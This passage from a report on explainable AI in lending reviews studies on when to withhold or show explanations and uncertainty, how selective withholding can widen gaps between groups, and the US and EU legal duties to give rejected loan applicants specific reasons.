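In a first experiment with 316 people, this policy led to more accurate decisions than always showing both. With the policy, participants who enjoy mental effort were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% on their own and 71% for the AI alone. A second experiment with 964 people confirmed the advantage, and the policy also beat both always giving only an explanation and choosing the type of help at random.

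But the policy used information about whether the AI was right, which no real withholding score has. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Even with that information, the gain was smaller than it could have been. Participants would have scored about 88% if they had followed the AI on all 15 questions it got right and been right on 59% of the other six.

Like ULER, the policy withheld the recommendation along with the explanation. The four options did not include showing a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a lender hid doubtful explanations but kept the predictions. Another result suggests that hiding only the recommendation can do harm, because when the AI was wrong, explanations without a recommendation misled people more often than any other kind of help.

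*Less or More* (2025) tested showing explanations for AI recommendations only some of the time on very small screens. Participants preferred explanations that were always visible over an adaptive version that worked inefficiently. The study recommends showing explanations automatically when the AI may be wrong or the user may be surprised. A typical withholding rule does the opposite and hides explanations in doubtful cases.

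None of these experiments used an uncertainty score to hide unreliable explanations while leaving the predictions visible, then compared the resulting decisions with those of people who saw everything. A lender would need that comparison, and could make it by giving loan officers the same past applications under three conditions: every explanation shown, the doubtful ones hidden, or the same number hidden at random.

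### Showing the uncertainty to people

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) more directly tested the alternative of showing an explanation with its uncertainty. Participants accepted or rejected wines based on a predicted quality score and an explanation of it. Some of the measurements behind the score were uncertain. One version of the explanation showed the resulting uncertainty in each feature's weight. Another, called Suppress, shifted weight from the uncertain features to other features. In one example, it cut the weight of an uncertain alcohol measurement from 2.5 to 1.3.

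The results from 131 participants favored Suppress. Showing the uncertainty made each decision three seconds (20%) slower but no better. Suppress raised the number of correct decisions from 12.6 to about 13.9 out of 15 and increased trust, although Wang and colleagues consider the effect on decisions less clear than the effect on trust.

These results don't show that shrinking the weights is safe. Wang and colleagues chose wines for which the system's predictions were good, so trusting it more could only help. They didn't test whether people would follow it when it was wrong. They also warn that some users might conclude that the uncertain features hardly affect the prediction. On a denial notice, this could hide a principal reason.

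Other evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people checked facts with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The three groups were equally confident and reported relying on the AI about equally. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an earlier study in which stating the AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a yes-or-no question. Stating confidence as a frequency, such as "right in 7 of 10 similar cases", helped people judge how far to trust the AI but didn't improve their decisions. Differences between users may explain part of the variation, since *Why not both?* (2023) found that people's self-confidence significantly affected their accuracy when they had an AI's help.

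Almost all of this research concerns people who decide whether to follow an AI. A rejected loan applicant doesn't have that choice, so withholding an explanation can't protect them from relying on the AI too much. They need the explanation to find errors, challenge the decision or apply more successfully next time.

### Who goes without

Withholding may also affect some groups more than others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured the fidelity of several explanation methods on four tabular datasets. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found that such gaps were more likely when the black box was complex and nonlinear, which is when people most need a surrogate.

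If a withholding score detects bad explanations equally well in every group, the group with more bad explanations will receive fewer explanations. If the score works less well for one group, that group will instead see more of the bad ones. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in two groups, and its score finds most of the bad explanations in group A but few in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
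|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Bad explanations | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 140 (14%) |
| Bad explanations withheld | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Good explanations withheld | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Answer rate | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| Failure rate among shown | 3% | 24% | 7% |

Withholding halves the overall failure rate, and the answer rates are nearly equal. But explanations shown to people in group B, which were three times as likely to be bad as those shown to people in group A, are now eight times as likely.

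*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting classifiers decline to answer can widen accuracy gaps between groups. The widening was easy to miss because average accuracy usually improved. Declining could still work well for classifiers that were equally accurate for every group when they answered everything. For a lender, this suggests making explanations about equally good for each group before choosing a threshold for withholding them.

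Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, offer a partial remedy. Their algorithm adjusts an existing classifier so that it meets limits on both abstention and unfairness. The adjustment doesn't require known outcomes, so a lender can collect the data for it quickly. They designed the algorithm for predictions, so it would need to be adapted for explanations.

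If a surrogate really is worse for group B, the lender can equalize answer rates only by showing that group more bad explanations or by withholding good ones from group A. Improving the explanations for group B avoids both.

Small tables make such differences hard to detect. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures the largest gap between any group's fidelity and the overall average. With 50 test records, a small group's fidelity may again be estimated from about five people. The lender may not even know which applicants belong to each group, because outside mortgage lending, US law generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex.

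### When the law requires reasons

As noted earlier, a US lender still owes rejected applicants accurate, specific reasons, even if its surrogate is unreliable.

EU law imposes similar duties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people affected by a fully automated decision with serious consequences can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how, and that just providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could satisfy the duty.

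Adding a loan officer doesn't necessarily remove this duty. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, also gives consumers a right to a clear explanation when their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing.

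Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers credit scoring and many other high-risk uses, even when a person makes the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Under the Act's original timetable, it applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, until as late as December 2027, so a lender needs to check which date now applies. A delay would not affect the lender's duties under data protection and credit law.

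These laws require reasons, but the reasons don't have to come from a surrogate. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in its interpretation, accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed.

A lender with a black box can do something similar with the corrections described earlier, querying the model again after correcting each factor and each pair of factors. In the original loan example, the notice would then list history and utilization. With 20 factors, this takes

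$$20+\frac{20\times19}{2}=210$$

queries, which a small model can answer almost immediately. The result also comes close to what the EU court suggested.

If the black box had too little data on similar applicants, its prediction is still unreliable. The lender should then send the case to a loan officer, who can look at other evidence such as bank statements. If the officer also denies the loan, the lender still owes the applicant specific reasons. "Our model had little data on people like you" would not be enough, because it doesn't tell the applicant which factors counted against them.

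If many denials need this treatment, the lender should consider using a readable model for all decisions, or a hybrid in which the black box can only approve. With a few hundred records, the loss of accuracy may be too small to measure, and the lender could then give every rejected applicant the actual reasons.
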